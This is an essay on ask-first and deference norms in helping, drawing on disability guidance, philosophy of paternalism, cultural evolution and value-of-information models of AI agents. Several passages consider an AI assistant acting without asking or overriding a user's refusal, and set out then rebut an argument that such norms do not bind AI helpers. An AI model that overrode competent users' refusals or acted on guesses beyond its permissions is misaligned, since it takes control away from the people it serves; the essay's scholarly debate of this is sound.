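# Do Ask-First Norms in Helping Protect People's Welfare, or Only Face and Helpers' Effort?

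## Ask-first norms and the rival explanations of them

An ask-first norm is the expectation that a helper gets the other person's agreement before helping. Suppose a woman with a white cane stops at a kerb, and you wonder whether to take her across. Sight Advice FAQ's *If I see someone with a white stick* recommends introducing yourself, asking whether she wants help, letting her take your arm if she does, and not being offended if she doesn't.

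A wider norm, the deference norm, covers how the stranger responds to the woman's answer and to anything else she says on the way over. Under this norm, a helper follows the other person's stated wishes, including a refusal, even when the helper disagrees. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Do's and Don'ts When Interacting with a Person who is Blind* advises helpers to respect a blind person's wishes and not to insist once they have declined. A helper can follow the ask-first norm and still break the deference norm, for example by getting the woman's agreement to cross and then ignoring her when she wants to slow down. In *The Be Helpful Guide* (2024), a booklet from the British sight-loss charity RNIB, a deaf-blind woman named Jane describes guides who rush her through crowds without explanation. She compares it to being in a washing machine and wishes they would first ask how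 best to help.

Researchers also sort help by who starts it. If the woman calls out to ask whether the road is clear, the answer she gets is requested help, which many papers call reactive. Anything the stranger starts is unasked help, which the papers call anticipatory, proactive or unsolicited. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, divide unasked help into offering, where the helper proposes something and waits for a yes, and providing, where the helper does it without waiting. The stranger offers help by asking "Would you like a hand?" and provides it by taking her elbow. An ask-first norm allows offering unasked help but not providing it. Some settings have a stricter norm, under which the helper should wait for a request and not even offer.

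Sometimes asking is impossible. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* takes from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and shares no language with the bystander. Paternalism is interfering with someone against their will on the ground that they will be better off for it. "Soft" paternalism permits the bystander to hold the man back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander must let him. Soft paternalism therefore keeps the deference norm but delays applying it.

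### Five things the norms might do

One obvious reason to ask is to get information. A woman with a white cane who pauses at a kerb may be listening to the traffic or waiting for a friend, so the pause is weak evidence that she needs help. RNIB tells readers to ask whether the person needs help, since they may not, and then what kind, since they may want only the number of the bus. The cane is weaker evidence than a stranger might think, because by RNIB's figure 93% of blind or partially sighted people can see something, such as shapes or colours. They also typically know where they are going, according to APH ConnectCenter's *How to Walk with a Guide*, an American tip sheet.

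When the stranger guesses wrong, the woman bears the wrong-help loss. Dave, another contributor to RNIB's guide, was getting out of a taxi at a hospital when the driver grabbed his arm and pushed him towards the entrance, then let go partway and disappeared. Dave ended up lost, and annoyed that the driver had never asked what he needed. Asking is an easy way to avoid such losses, and decision theorists can write the trade-off as an inequality between the loss from asking and the expected loss from guessing.

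Now suppose the stranger correctly guesses that the woman wants to cross, takes her elbow and gets her over safely. He may still have done her some harm, because asking would have left the decision to her and treated her as able to make it. On this explanation, the norm protects competence and control, which are themselves parts of a person's welfare. The closest thing psychologists measure is self-threat, the feeling that an event calls one's competence or independence into question. Harari and Amir use questionnaire items such as "This helper makes me question my competence." If asking spares people that feeling and keeps them in charge, then being asked has value apart from anything the helper learns.

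A less flattering explanation is that the norm saves face. The sociologist Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. In the case of help, the relevant claims are to be competent and not to be imposed on. People feel bad when an encounter gives them a worse image than they expected, and Goffman's point is that we expect each other to protect everyone's face, not only our own. (Politeness theory, the linguists' account of how speakers soften offers and requests, starts from the same idea.)

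Both people at the kerb have something to lose, because help can imply that the woman can't manage, and she can snub the stranger in front of a queue. *Understanding Suicide Stigma in Fly-In/Fly-Out Workers* reports both fears among workers who fly in to remote sites for their shifts. Those who might have offered help to a colleague in distress expected a hostile brush-off, while those who might have sought it expected their workmates to laugh and tell them to toughen up.

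Another explanation is that ask-first norms save helpers effort. Guiding someone takes minutes, an unwanted offer wastes them, and waiting for requests shifts the work of noticing a need onto the person who has it. Niiya, Handron and Markus (2022), in *Will This Help Be Helpful?*, asked 86 Americans and 96 Japanese to imagine walking past a stranger who had tripped over a kerb, and to give four reasons why they wouldn't stop. Burden or risk to themselves made up about 10% of the reasons in each country. The stranger's needs came up more often, in 18% of the American reasons and 26% of the Japanese ones, with answers such as "It could have been an unwelcome favor."

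Those figures are only weak evidence against the effort explanation. People explaining why they left someone on the ground have a strong motive to find a considerate reason, and many cited the appointment they were walking to, even though the scenario had made them early for it. They were also explaining why they would not help, which isn't quite the same as explaining why one should ask.

The remaining explanation is that the norm honours a right that holds whatever the effect on welfare. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Bob, a stroke patient who understands that he needs a feeding tube to survive but refuses the operation because he doesn't think it worth the risk. His doctor may try to change his mind but must not operate. Groll argues that Bob's refusal works like an order, excluding considerations about Bob's good from the doctor's decision rather than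 outweighing them. He accepts that Bob's deciding for himself is probably also part of what is good for Bob, but counts this as a different kind of reason for obeying him.

In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) argues that competent adults have an exclusive right to act solely, or overridingly, for the sake of their own good, so anyone else who acts this way for them needs their authorisation. Groll adds that the right does not forbid surprise parties or require helpers to ask every time, because authorisation is often implicit. Friends can normally presume it, and partners give each other broad leave to look after one another. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) replies that Groll has identified the wrong right. Groll leaves open whether people have the right Groll describes because having it does them good. If they do, the rights explanation ultimately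 rests on welfare.

### Whose embarrassment

Explanations based on face can concern welfare, just as those based on information and control do, but it depends on whose face is protected. Embarrassment is unpleasant, so if the stranger seizes the woman's arm at a busy crossing and people stare, she is worse off in the same sense in which a bruise would make her worse off. If he keeps his distance because he is afraid of looking foolish, avoiding that embarrassment matters to his own welfare but does nothing for hers, and the dispute is about whether the norms protect the person on the receiving end.

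Embarrassment can also stop recipients from asking for help they want. One respondent to the UK survey in *Food Insecurity in Individuals with Eating Disorders* wanted a referral to a food bank but was too embarrassed to ask her treatment team for it, and her illness made her feel that asking was greedy. Embarrassment can have a similar effect when much less is at stake. In *Embarrassment in consumer help-seeking*, Liang and Qin (2026) ran experiments on situations such as using gym equipment and ordering wine. People who accept social hierarchy were less willing to ask staff for help, and Liang and Qin link that reluctance to anticipated embarrassment.

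Bohns and Flynn (2010), in *Why didn't you just ask?*, found across four studies that people in a position to help underestimate how far embarrassment deters others from asking, and so may overestimate how many will ask. This is a problem for the stricter norm of waiting for a request, because a helper who waits will tend to read silence as "no need" even though some people stay silent out of embarrassment.

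Being asked is also sometimes unwelcome, and concern for face can make the answer unreliable. One of Groll's characters, Ernest, is deep in debt and wants his friend Sabina to pay some of it off, but he is too embarrassed to ask and would much prefer that she did it without consulting him. If Sabina did ask, he might well say no to keep up appearances, and then her question would have left him worse off and his answer would have misled her.

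### Three accounts of welfare

Whether control counts as part of welfare depends on what welfare is. Philosophers use the word to mean how well a person's life goes for that person, and they commonly divide theories of it into three kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* does. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people even if they neither bring pleasure nor satisfy a desire, and some of these theorists include autonomy.

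Another version of the Ernest story shows how much the choice can matter. In this one, it has never occurred to Ernest that anyone might pay his debts. Sabina secretly pays them down, and he would be very upset to find out. Suppose he never does, and suppose also (adding to Groll's case) that he wants above all to clear the debt by his own work.

Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists can agree on the facts of Ernest's case and still disagree about his welfare. A hedonist would say he is better off, because he has fewer worries and no hurt feelings. A desire theorist would count it against his welfare that the thing he most wanted has not happened, even though he believes it has. He is a little like someone plugged into Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, who seems to be writing a great novel but isn't. The spare money presumably satisfies other desires of his,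 so the desire theorist's verdict depends on how strong each desire is. An objective list theorist who counts autonomy would say that Ernest has gained whatever goods the money brings but lost some control over his own life.

The same goes for the woman at the kerb. On the experience account, control over the crossing matters only through how having or losing it feels to her, now or later. On the desire account, it matters if she wants it, and some people would rather someone just took their arm. On a list that includes autonomy, it can matter even if she neither notices nor minds. This affects what any study of helping can show. Measurements of mood or health bear directly on the experience account. But if a person's good includes being respected as an independent agent, better measurements alone won't settle whether overriding someone left them better off, which the Stanford Encyclopedia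 of Philosophy entry on paternalism describes as partly a normative matter.

### What each explanation predicts

We can tell most of the explanations apart by considering three changes in circumstances. The helper could become much better at predicting what the other person needs and wants, the audience could go away, or helping could become effortless. The table shows what should happen to the case for asking under each change.

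| What the norm is for | The helper knows more | Nobody is watching | The helper's effort costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about needs | Weakens, and vanishes once no answer would change what the helper does | Unchanged | Unchanged, since wrong help still costs the recipient |
| Competence and control | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Face | Mostly unchanged | Weakens | Mostly unchanged |
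| Helper's effort | Weakens, since less help goes to waste | Unchanged | Vanishes |
| A right | Unchanged, unless the helper knows of a standing permission | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The entries for face need some explanation. Embarrassment arises mostly in public, as Liang and Qin note, so an empty street should reduce the threat to the woman's face, but she can still lose face in front of the helper. A clean test would need a helper whose opinion of her she doesn't care about. A better-informed helper wouldn't obviously protect her face either, because a stranger who knows exactly what she can't do may embarrass her more than one who blunders. Help that takes no effort might reduce the threat slightly, because unwanted help can leave the recipient feeling indebted, as Niiya and colleagues point out, and effortless help leaves less to repay.

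The competence-and-control explanation has almost the same row in the table as the rights explanation, so none of these three changes can distinguish them. They differ when overriding someone leaves that person better off overall, even counting the loss of control. In that case, the helper may go ahead if control matters only as part of welfare, but if there is a right, Bob's doctor still may not operate. No experiment can decide between those answers, because they concern what the helper ought to do.

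The table is also about whether there is still a reason to ask, which is separate from whether people keep asking. People can keep a custom after the reason for it is gone, so a norm's survival in a new setting is poor evidence that it still does any good there.

If ask-first norms exist mainly to save face and spare helpers effort, an AI helper that can predict people's needs well, in private and with almost no effort, could justifiably stop asking first. If the norms also protect the recipient's competence and control, or respect a right, the AI should keep asking however well it predicts.

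## Philosophical arguments about what the norms show

### What the helper doesn't know

The classic argument that deference is good for the person helped is that outsiders know too little to overrule them. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that even very ordinary people are far better placed than anyone else to know their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be false, or may be true of most people but not of the person they want to help. For example, a stranger may believe that blind people at kerbs usually want help. Even if he is right, the blind woman in front of him may be waiting for a friend.

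Mill adds that other people's interest in someone's well-being is trifling compared with that person's own, except where there is strong personal attachment.

Mill's argument against society overruling people through law and opinion supports the deference norm much better than the ask-first norm. He lets others offer advice, and even press it on someone who doesn't want it, so long as that person makes the final decision. He also complains that "the common notions of politeness" stop people from doing each other the service of pointing out their faults, so he thought that at least some polite reticence is bad for the person it spares.

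The economist Hayek made a related argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Besides scientific knowledge, he says, people have knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. A planner can't get this from statistics, because statisticians lump together things whose differences may matter for the decision. People can use such knowledge only if others leave the decision to them or make it with their "active coöperation".

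Hayek argued that the price system lets people in markets respond to conditions they don't know about. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. He doesn't discuss helping, but an answer to an offer works in a similar way. Provided he asks, the stranger can treat her well without understanding her. If she says "No, thanks," he learns what to do without learning about the friend, the traffic or the last person who grabbed her arm.

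Both arguments depend on facts that could change. Hayek was arguing against a central board that used aggregate statistics, but a program that has followed one person's daily life for years has detailed information about her. If the program knew what she wanted as reliably as she did, neither argument would give it a reason to ask.

Mill has another argument that would still hold if helpers got better at predicting what people want. He says that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone might be steered down a good path and kept out of harm without ever using them, and Mill asks what that person would be worth as a human being. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and try cases, and says it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for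 them. On this view, a helper that always guesses right and never asks could do harm by leaving people nothing to decide. Mill offers no data on whether people lose the ability to choose when others choose for them.

### Customs that work for reasons nobody knows

Some writers argue that we should be slow to drop a custom even when nobody can say what it is for. The essayist G. K. Chesterton gave the best-known version in *The Thing* (1929), in a passage that the Society of G.K. Chesterton reprints in *Taking a Fence Down*. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses to let him until he can explain the fence's use, and then may let him destroy it.

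Chesterton's principle is weaker than people often assume. Someone who says that ask-first norms save face and spare helpers trouble has identified a use for the norms, and if that explanation is correct, Chesterton has no further objection to removing them. He also leaves open who benefits. He goes on to say, in lines quoted in *On Chesterton's Fence* (Muehlenberg, 2022), that whoever put up the fence thought it would be "a good thing for somebody", and that person could be the helper.

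Customs also differ from fences in that many grew up without anyone designing them. Hayek says that we constantly follow rules whose meaning we don't understand, and so benefit from knowledge that none of us individually has. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how this could happen in *The Secret of Our Success*, which the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* excerpts at length.

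Henrich's main example is manioc (cassava), a starchy root that grows where few other crops can. Its bitter varieties release cyanide when people eat them. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, the starch and the fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this.

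Suppose one of these women tried to save time. She might reasonably decide that the steps were meant to remove the bitter taste, drop some of them, and find that a much shorter process still removed it. Boiling is enough to remove the taste and to prevent the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning, so her family would seem fine and she would have more time for her children. Years or decades later, the family would begin to develop goitres, nerve damage or paralysis in the legs, and would have trouble linking these to a change in the cooking.

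Henrich calls the procedure causally opaque, meaning that people who follow it can't easily work out what its steps do. It can spread anyway because people copy neighbours who are healthier and more successful, often without knowing which habits made them so.

Ask-first norms could be opaque in the same way. A helper who takes over a task can see that it got done. If the other person slowly loses the skill or confidence to do it, the loss comes later and has many possible causes.

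Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the manioc example shows blind trust in tradition. They asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the primary research on it, whether the final wait affects the taste. She said that it ferments the dough, giving the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman's bread turned out. The laborious early steps also have an obvious benefit, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate illness. Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may have learned to like the taste because the custom came first. They suggest giving people from several cultures bread made with and without the final wait to see whether the preference is general.

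That dispute is about why people keep the custom, but there is separate evidence that processing protects them. In *Konzo*, Nzwalo and Cliff (2011) review research on the disease of that name, which suddenly and permanently damages people's ability to walk. Published papers had reported 6,788 cases in Africa up to 2009. Outbreaks occur when food is scarce and people eat little protein and take shortcuts in processing bitter cassava. Nzwalo and Cliff caution that the evidence for cyanide as the cause comes mainly from comparisons between communities, and that the mechanism is still unclear. Slower harm may be easier to miss. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes cognitive impairment among children in affected parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo who don't have konzo.

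We therefore have a reason, apart from the custom's survival, to think it is good for people. But the konzo research also shows a limit to relying on customs. Drought can raise the poison in the roots so far that the traditional methods no longer remove enough of it. More generally, Mill called customs "presumptive evidence" of what experience had taught people, but added that they are made for customary circumstances. An AI helper is not a customary circumstance, though the drought case shows that a new situation can call for more caution than the custom provides as well as less.

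### Why survival is weak evidence

Helping differs from cooking because a helper who doesn't ask suffers little if the help goes wrong. A Tukanoan cook eats her own bread, so if she skips a step that matters, her household gets ill and others are less likely to copy it. A stranger who drags a blind woman across a road she didn't want to cross walks away unharmed. Copying successful people will therefore favour asking only if recipients can make bad helpers worse off, for example by complaining about them or avoiding them.

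This allows a debunking argument, which explains why people follow a practice without assuming that it does the good its defenders claim. Asking first might survive because it signals respect, avoids quarrels or suits helpers. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, argue more generally that rules tend to favour whoever is best able to enforce them. One of their examples is an ask-first norm. After a quarrel over a borrowed horse, Cheyenne chiefs ruled that nobody could borrow horses without asking, and threatened to whip any borrower who tried to keep them. The wish to prevent such quarrels is enough to explain that rule.

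Deference, too, can have little to do with what is good for anyone. Singh and colleagues cite a study of Madagascar in which household rules forbade people to eat before their father, or to bring a case against him whether he was right or wrong. These rules show that fathers had power, but they aren't evidence of whether fathers knew best.

Singh and colleagues also criticise standard models of how norms persist. In these models, people punish rule-breakers for reasons unrelated to whether they benefit from the rule, such as avoiding punishment for failing to punish. Any behaviour can therefore persist as a norm, even a useless one. If groups compete, the more successful groups' norms may spread, but what is good for a group need not be good for the person receiving help. The University of Notre Dame essay makes a similar objection to Henrich, that selection for survival and reproduction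 needn't favour customs that are more moral or more pleasant.

Some ask-first norms are also too recent for Henrich's process to have shaped them. *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) dates the rise of patient autonomy to the mid-twentieth century. People argued openly for giving patients more say, so the medical norm should be judged by those arguments and by how patients have fared under it.

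The debunking argument shows only that the survival of ask-first norms isn't evidence that they benefit recipients. It doesn't show that they fail to do so. Asking can keep the peace and also protect the person being helped, just as waiting while making manioc bread both improves the bread and removes cyanide.

To separate the two accounts, we would need to look at what happens to recipients. We could give people the same correct help with and without asking, then follow them long enough to detect slow effects on skill and confidence. If they do equally well either way, asking was at most a way to get information or be polite. We could also study places where recipients have little power to complain, since Singh and colleagues' theory predicts that helpers there will tend to stop asking. If recipients then become worse off, that would be similar to the konzo evidence, but if they don't, the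 debunkers have a stronger case.

It would also help to separate courtesy from control. A nurse can ask very politely but leave no real chance to say no, while a curt helper can do exactly what the recipient has told them to do. If the norms are only about face, recipients should do better with the nurse.

### An argument for dropping the norms

Someone persuaded by the debunking account might go further and argue that AI helpers can ignore the norms:

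1. Ask-first and deference norms serve only to save face and spare helpers effort.
2. A capable AI helper has neither concern.
3. A norm without its function does not bind.
4. Therefore, ask-first and deference norms do not bind a capable AI helper.

Premise 1 depends on the word "only", which a debunking argument can't establish. Even if face and effort are enough to explain why a norm exists, the norm may have other effects. Mill and Hayek each describe one. Asking brings out what the recipient knows (Hayek), and having to choose may keep up the ability to choose (Mill). A good enough predictor might make the first effect unnecessary, so the second is the better challenge to the premise, but someone has to show that it happens.

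Premise 2 is true of the AI's own face and labour, but the person being helped can still lose face. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, quote Kant's warning that a benefactor who shows he wants to put someone under an obligation humbles them in their own eyes, and so gives them no true benefit. An AI doesn't want gratitude, which may make its help less humbling. Its help could still make people feel incompetent, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

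Once the AI's work takes almost no effort, most of the remaining effort is the recipient's, who has to answer the AI's questions and undo its mistakes. An assistant that asks permission forty times a day is a nuisance. Sparing the recipient this effort is a better reason to ask less than any in the original argument, because it concerns the recipient's welfare, but it is also a reason for the AI not to act on bad guesses.

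Premise 3 doesn't hold as stated because norms can acquire new functions. Mill says people need general rules "in order that people may know what they have to expect". Someone who expects others to ask first may leave an angry letter on the desk overnight, confident that nobody will post it without asking. If an AI assistant posts it, the harm is the same whether the norm began as a way to protect people's welfare or as a matter of manners. We can repair the premise by saying that a norm doesn't bind where it has no function left. But then premise 1 has to cover every function the norms could serve when the helper is an AI, including ones they never had before.

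One new function of ask-first norms might be to catch repeated mistakes. A stranger who misreads a pause at the kerb makes one mistake, and the next stranger may read it correctly. But if one program helps ten million people and misreads one in a hundred, it misreads 100,000 people, and they will tend to be the same people every day, because the program keeps applying the same presumption to the same habits. They are likely to be the people Mill had in mind when he said that someone's circumstances or character may be "uncustomary".

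A shared program also has the advantage that its developers can correct a mistake for everyone at once, whereas strangers on the street don't learn from one another's mistakes. But the developers have to find out about the mistake first, and people who quietly put up with unwanted help won't tell them. Asking gives those people an easy way to say they don't want the help before they get it.

The conclusion also covers two norms, asking before helping and respecting a refusal, that need different arguments. Asking takes up the recipient's time, so asking less has some benefit. Once someone has refused, the asking is already done, and the helper can save effort by doing nothing. Even if all three premises were true of asking, ignoring the answer would need a further justification.

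### If the person's will settles the matter

In the arguments so far, the recipient's wishes matter because they indicate what is good for the recipient, or because following them does some good. If the norms instead respect a right, a competent adult's refusal settles what the helper may do, whether or not the custom of deferring makes people better off.

Kant says in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, that we can't do good to people by forcing a gift on them according to our own idea of happiness, unless they are young children or "the insane". We have to go by their idea of happiness. Baron and Fahmy explain that helping people, for Kant, means helping them pursue their own ends. Recipients can turn help down, but Kant doesn't require helpers to do whatever people ask. Helpers must not promote immoral ends, and they may decline to provide things they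 don't believe will make someone happy, unless that person has a right to them.

Kant supports asking less clearly than he supports deference. He says that a rich benefactor does better to help in complete secrecy, because the poor person then has no one to feel humbled by. Sabina does roughly this when she pays off Ernest's debts without telling him, which Groll counts as clearly paternalistic. Going by Kant's secrecy passage, a helper that had perfectly learned someone's idea of happiness might seem to have no need to ask. There may be nothing to learn, though, when a person's ends are still unsettled, because Kant thinks only that person can set them.

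Two later accounts describe what is insulting about unwanted help. Seana Shiffrin, in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), argues that someone can be paternalistic without being concerned for the other person's welfare. In a passage Groll quotes, she says it can be enough to act on the thought that one "knows better than the agent, or may better implement" what is rightly the agent's to do. This is awkward for the case for letting AI help without asking, because the supposed justification is that the AI knows better. Even if the program has no such thought, the people who decide to deploy it this way can.

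In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong counts an act as paternalistic only if it aims to benefit the person and rests on a negative judgement about their ability to manage the decision well themselves. He thinks paternalism wrongs people by denying them the standing of free and equal adults who can run their own lives. His account doesn't condemn all unasked help. A stranger who takes a woman's elbow because he assumes she can't judge traffic insults her, even if she did want to cross, but someone who picks up her dropped glove makes no judgement about her competence. An AI that reorders the coffee someone always buys seems closer to picking up the glove, while one that cancels an order because the buyer "doesn't really want it" seems closer to taking the elbow.

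On Groll's view, a refusal excludes other considerations rather than outweighing them, so Bob's doctor can do what Bob wants and still fail to respect his will. If she weighs his refusal against the benefits of the tube, and holds off only because the refusal happens to outweigh them this time, she has treated it as one consideration among others when it should have settled the question.

The same distinction applies to software. A program that treats a refusal as strong evidence about the user's welfare may behave for years exactly like one that treats it as final, so observing ordinary use won't show which kind a program is. Their behavior differs only when the first program assigns a high enough probability to the user being mistaken that it overrides the refusal.

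Consent raises a similar problem for prediction. Bromwich and Millum (2026) say in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that competent people can waive their claims against interference by giving consent. Because consent is something a person gives, a correct prediction that the woman would agree to have her elbow taken isn't consent, although a standing permission she gave earlier could be. Groll thinks that the present wishes of people who can't decide still count for something but don't have this authority. The dispute over patient preference predictors, programs meant to estimate what such patients would choose, therefore concerns people whose own will can't settle the matter in the usual way.

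Because a competent person's will has authority, the factual dispute is irrelevant to whether a doctor may operate on Bob. It still matters when deciding whether a helper should interrupt someone with an offer, since nobody has refused anything yet, and how much an AI can safely treat as implied by the permissions its user has already given.

### The welfarist reply

Welfarists hold that what ultimately matters is how well people's lives go. They can still explain much of what Kant and Groll want. Mill calls the free development of individuality "one of the leading essentials of well-being", so someone who loses a choice loses part of what makes their life go well.

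They can also defend a firm rule. Mill thinks the mistakes people make by ignoring advice are far outweighed by the evil of letting others force them into what those others consider good for them. If that's right, doctors who treat every competent refusal as final will do better overall than doctors who make exceptions whenever they feel sure. The rule would then closely resemble the authority Groll describes, but its results would be what justified it.

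Bob is a hard case for this reply. The feeding tube carries minimal risk, and he will die without it. Suppose the doctor knows he would be glad of it afterwards and that operating wouldn't weaken anyone else's trust in doctors. A welfarist must either say that she should operate or explain why she should follow a rule that does harm in this case. *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* notes that defenders of paternalism often choose the first option and question whether autonomy should always outweigh other principles.

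Welfarists can argue that a helper who is far better at running someone's life might have a claim to take it over. Kant makes exceptions for young children, and Groll for people who can't make the decision in question, which suggests that authority over one's own life depends partly on being able to run it. The usual answer is that competence is a threshold. A patient has to understand a choice well enough to make it, but not as well as the doctor does. Doctors have long known more about surgery than their patients without gaining the right to operate on people who refuse, and on this view an AI that knows even more would be in the same position.

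A welfarist can accept the threshold as a rule for helpers who often misjudge other people's good. Part of the reason for the rule would not apply to an AI that rarely made this mistake. The harm of losing control and the danger of giving anyone the power to overrule others would still support the rule, and a welfarist would have to weigh both against the good the AI could do.

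## Decision models of asking before acting

Weighing a question against the good that immediate help might do requires a measure of what the question is worth. Decision theorists use the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. An answer has value in this sense only if it might change what the helper does, so someone who plans to ignore refusals gains little by asking. If the stranger at the kerb would take the woman's elbow whatever she said, asking would only delay them both.

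*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent can calculate whether to ask the user a question before acting. The agent starts with probabilities for what the user might want. It works out how well each possible action would turn out on average, and the best of these averages is the value of acting now. Then, for each answer the user could give, it revises the probabilities and picks the best action again. The value of information is the average result across those answers minus the value of acting now. The agent should ask only if this difference exceeds the burden the question places on the user.

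An answer can't make the expected result worse, because a helper can always ignore it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) develop a version of this well-known result in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They assume that a question changes only what the helper knows, not the value of any action. On that assumption, guiding a woman who has just said yes is worth exactly as much as guiding her without asking. Anyone who thinks that being asked is good in itself will reject this, so the rule below includes a separate term for being asked.

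### The ask-or-act inequality

Let p be the probability that the recipient wants the help, B its benefit to her if she wants it, and L the loss if she doesn't. The helper spends effort e on helping. Asking places a burden c_h on the helper and c_r on the recipient, mostly in time and attention. The value of being asked, v, is the good or harm the question itself does the recipient, apart from the information it yields.

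A helper who acts at once always spends e. The expected result for the two people together is:

pB − (1 − p)L − e

A helper who asks first pays for the question but then helps only if the answer is yes. He therefore spends e only with probability p, and never causes the wrong-help loss:

p(B − e) + v − c_h − c_r

Wanted help arrives either way, so pB cancels when we subtract the first line from the second. Asking beats acting when:

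(1 − p)(L + e) + v > c_h + c_r

The first term is the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by everything a wrong guess wastes.

The derivation adds both people's gains and losses on one scale, which someone who believes in rights would not accept as decisive. It also assumes that the recipient answers truthfully and that the helper respects a refusal.

Helpers can also do nothing. Asking is better than doing nothing when p(B − e) + v exceeds the burden of the question. When v is small, a helper should usually do nothing if help is unlikely to be welcome, ask if the probability is moderate, and act if nearly sure. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes his program LookOut, which made this three-way choice. It analyzed each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability and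 on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check.

### A worked example

For now, v is zero, and everything is measured in minutes that people would give up. A human helper is 90% sure that the recipient wants a favour that takes 20 minutes. An unwanted favour would be as bad for the recipient as losing 5 minutes, and a question would be as bad for each of them as losing 1. The other rows replace the human helper with a machine that loses nothing by helping or asking.

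| Helper | p | L | e | (1 − p)(L + e) | c_h + c_r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.9 | 5 | 20 | 2.5 | 2 | Ask |
| Machine | 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Act |
| Machine, worse mistakes | 0.9 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Ask |
| Machine, worse mistakes, better predictions | 0.99 | 30 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | Act |

The first two rows are the strongest case for letting a machine drop the ask-first norm. Removing the helper's effort takes away 2 of the 2.5 on the left, so the machine should go ahead where the human should have asked. But the recipient's possible loss remains, and if it is large enough, the machine should ask too.

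But a machine also spends nothing on asking, which halves the right-hand side and gives it more reason to ask. With L = 5, the human should ask whenever he is less than 92% sure, and the machine only when it is less than 80% sure. With L = 30, the cut-offs are 96% for the human and almost 97% for the machine, so the machine should ask slightly more often. In general, a machine has more reason to ask than a human whenever the human's cost of asking, c_h, is greater than the effort he can expect to save by asking, (1 − p)e.

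Splitting the totals shows who benefits. In the first row, the helper loses 1 by asking and saves an expected 2, while the recipient loses 1 and saves only 0.5, so she would have been slightly better off if he had gone ahead without asking. That row fits the debunking account, because the norm spares the helper effort at her expense. If L rises to 30 with the same human helper, the recipient gains 2 from the question, twice what he gains. The same norm can therefore serve helpers in small favours and recipients in weighty ones. The machine's own terms are zero, so its inequality depends only on what the recipient loses and saves.

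Untruthful answers can cancel a gain as small as the one in the first row. Suppose the favour is worth 40 to someone who wants it. If 3% of those people say no out of embarrassment, the expected loss from their refusals is 0.54, more than the 0.5 gained by asking.

People's choices follow the same pattern, at least in hypothetical scenes. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants chose to ask more often when the bartender couldn't tell whether the customer wanted a cocktail or a soft drink, but only if the list of drinks was long. If it was short, they tended to read out the whole list, which is safe and takes little effort.

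In a second experiment, 120 people read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated how likely they were to ask. Their ratings were about 20 points out of 100 higher when there was more than one cabinet, but no higher for three cabinets than for two. Ratings also rose, though by much less, when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer rather than opening the wrong cabinet. The situations were imagined, and in each one somebody had already made a request. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that asking can also have social drawbacks, such as looking incompetent to a superior, but they didn't vary those.

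### Programs that apply the rule

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on four tasks, using language models to estimate the probabilities. In two, the agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or which of 15 diseases a patient had, for 10 points. In the other two, it chose flights for a user with hidden preferences, or shopped from instructions with details such as size and colour removed. When the penalty per question was the same, the agent kept asking longer about the disease than about the animal, as it should when L is larger.

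Their rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, both of which the researchers tuned for each condition. When each question deducted 0.05 points, one model using the rule scored 5.01 on the combined guessing games, against 3.65 with the best alternative.

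The program did badly when each question lost it 0.20 points, finishing at −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. A correct calculation would have led it to ask nothing, so it probably overestimated how much its questions would help. This is a practical reason for caution about the rule, because an agent needs a good estimate of p to use it, and Dong and colleagues found the models' probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals.

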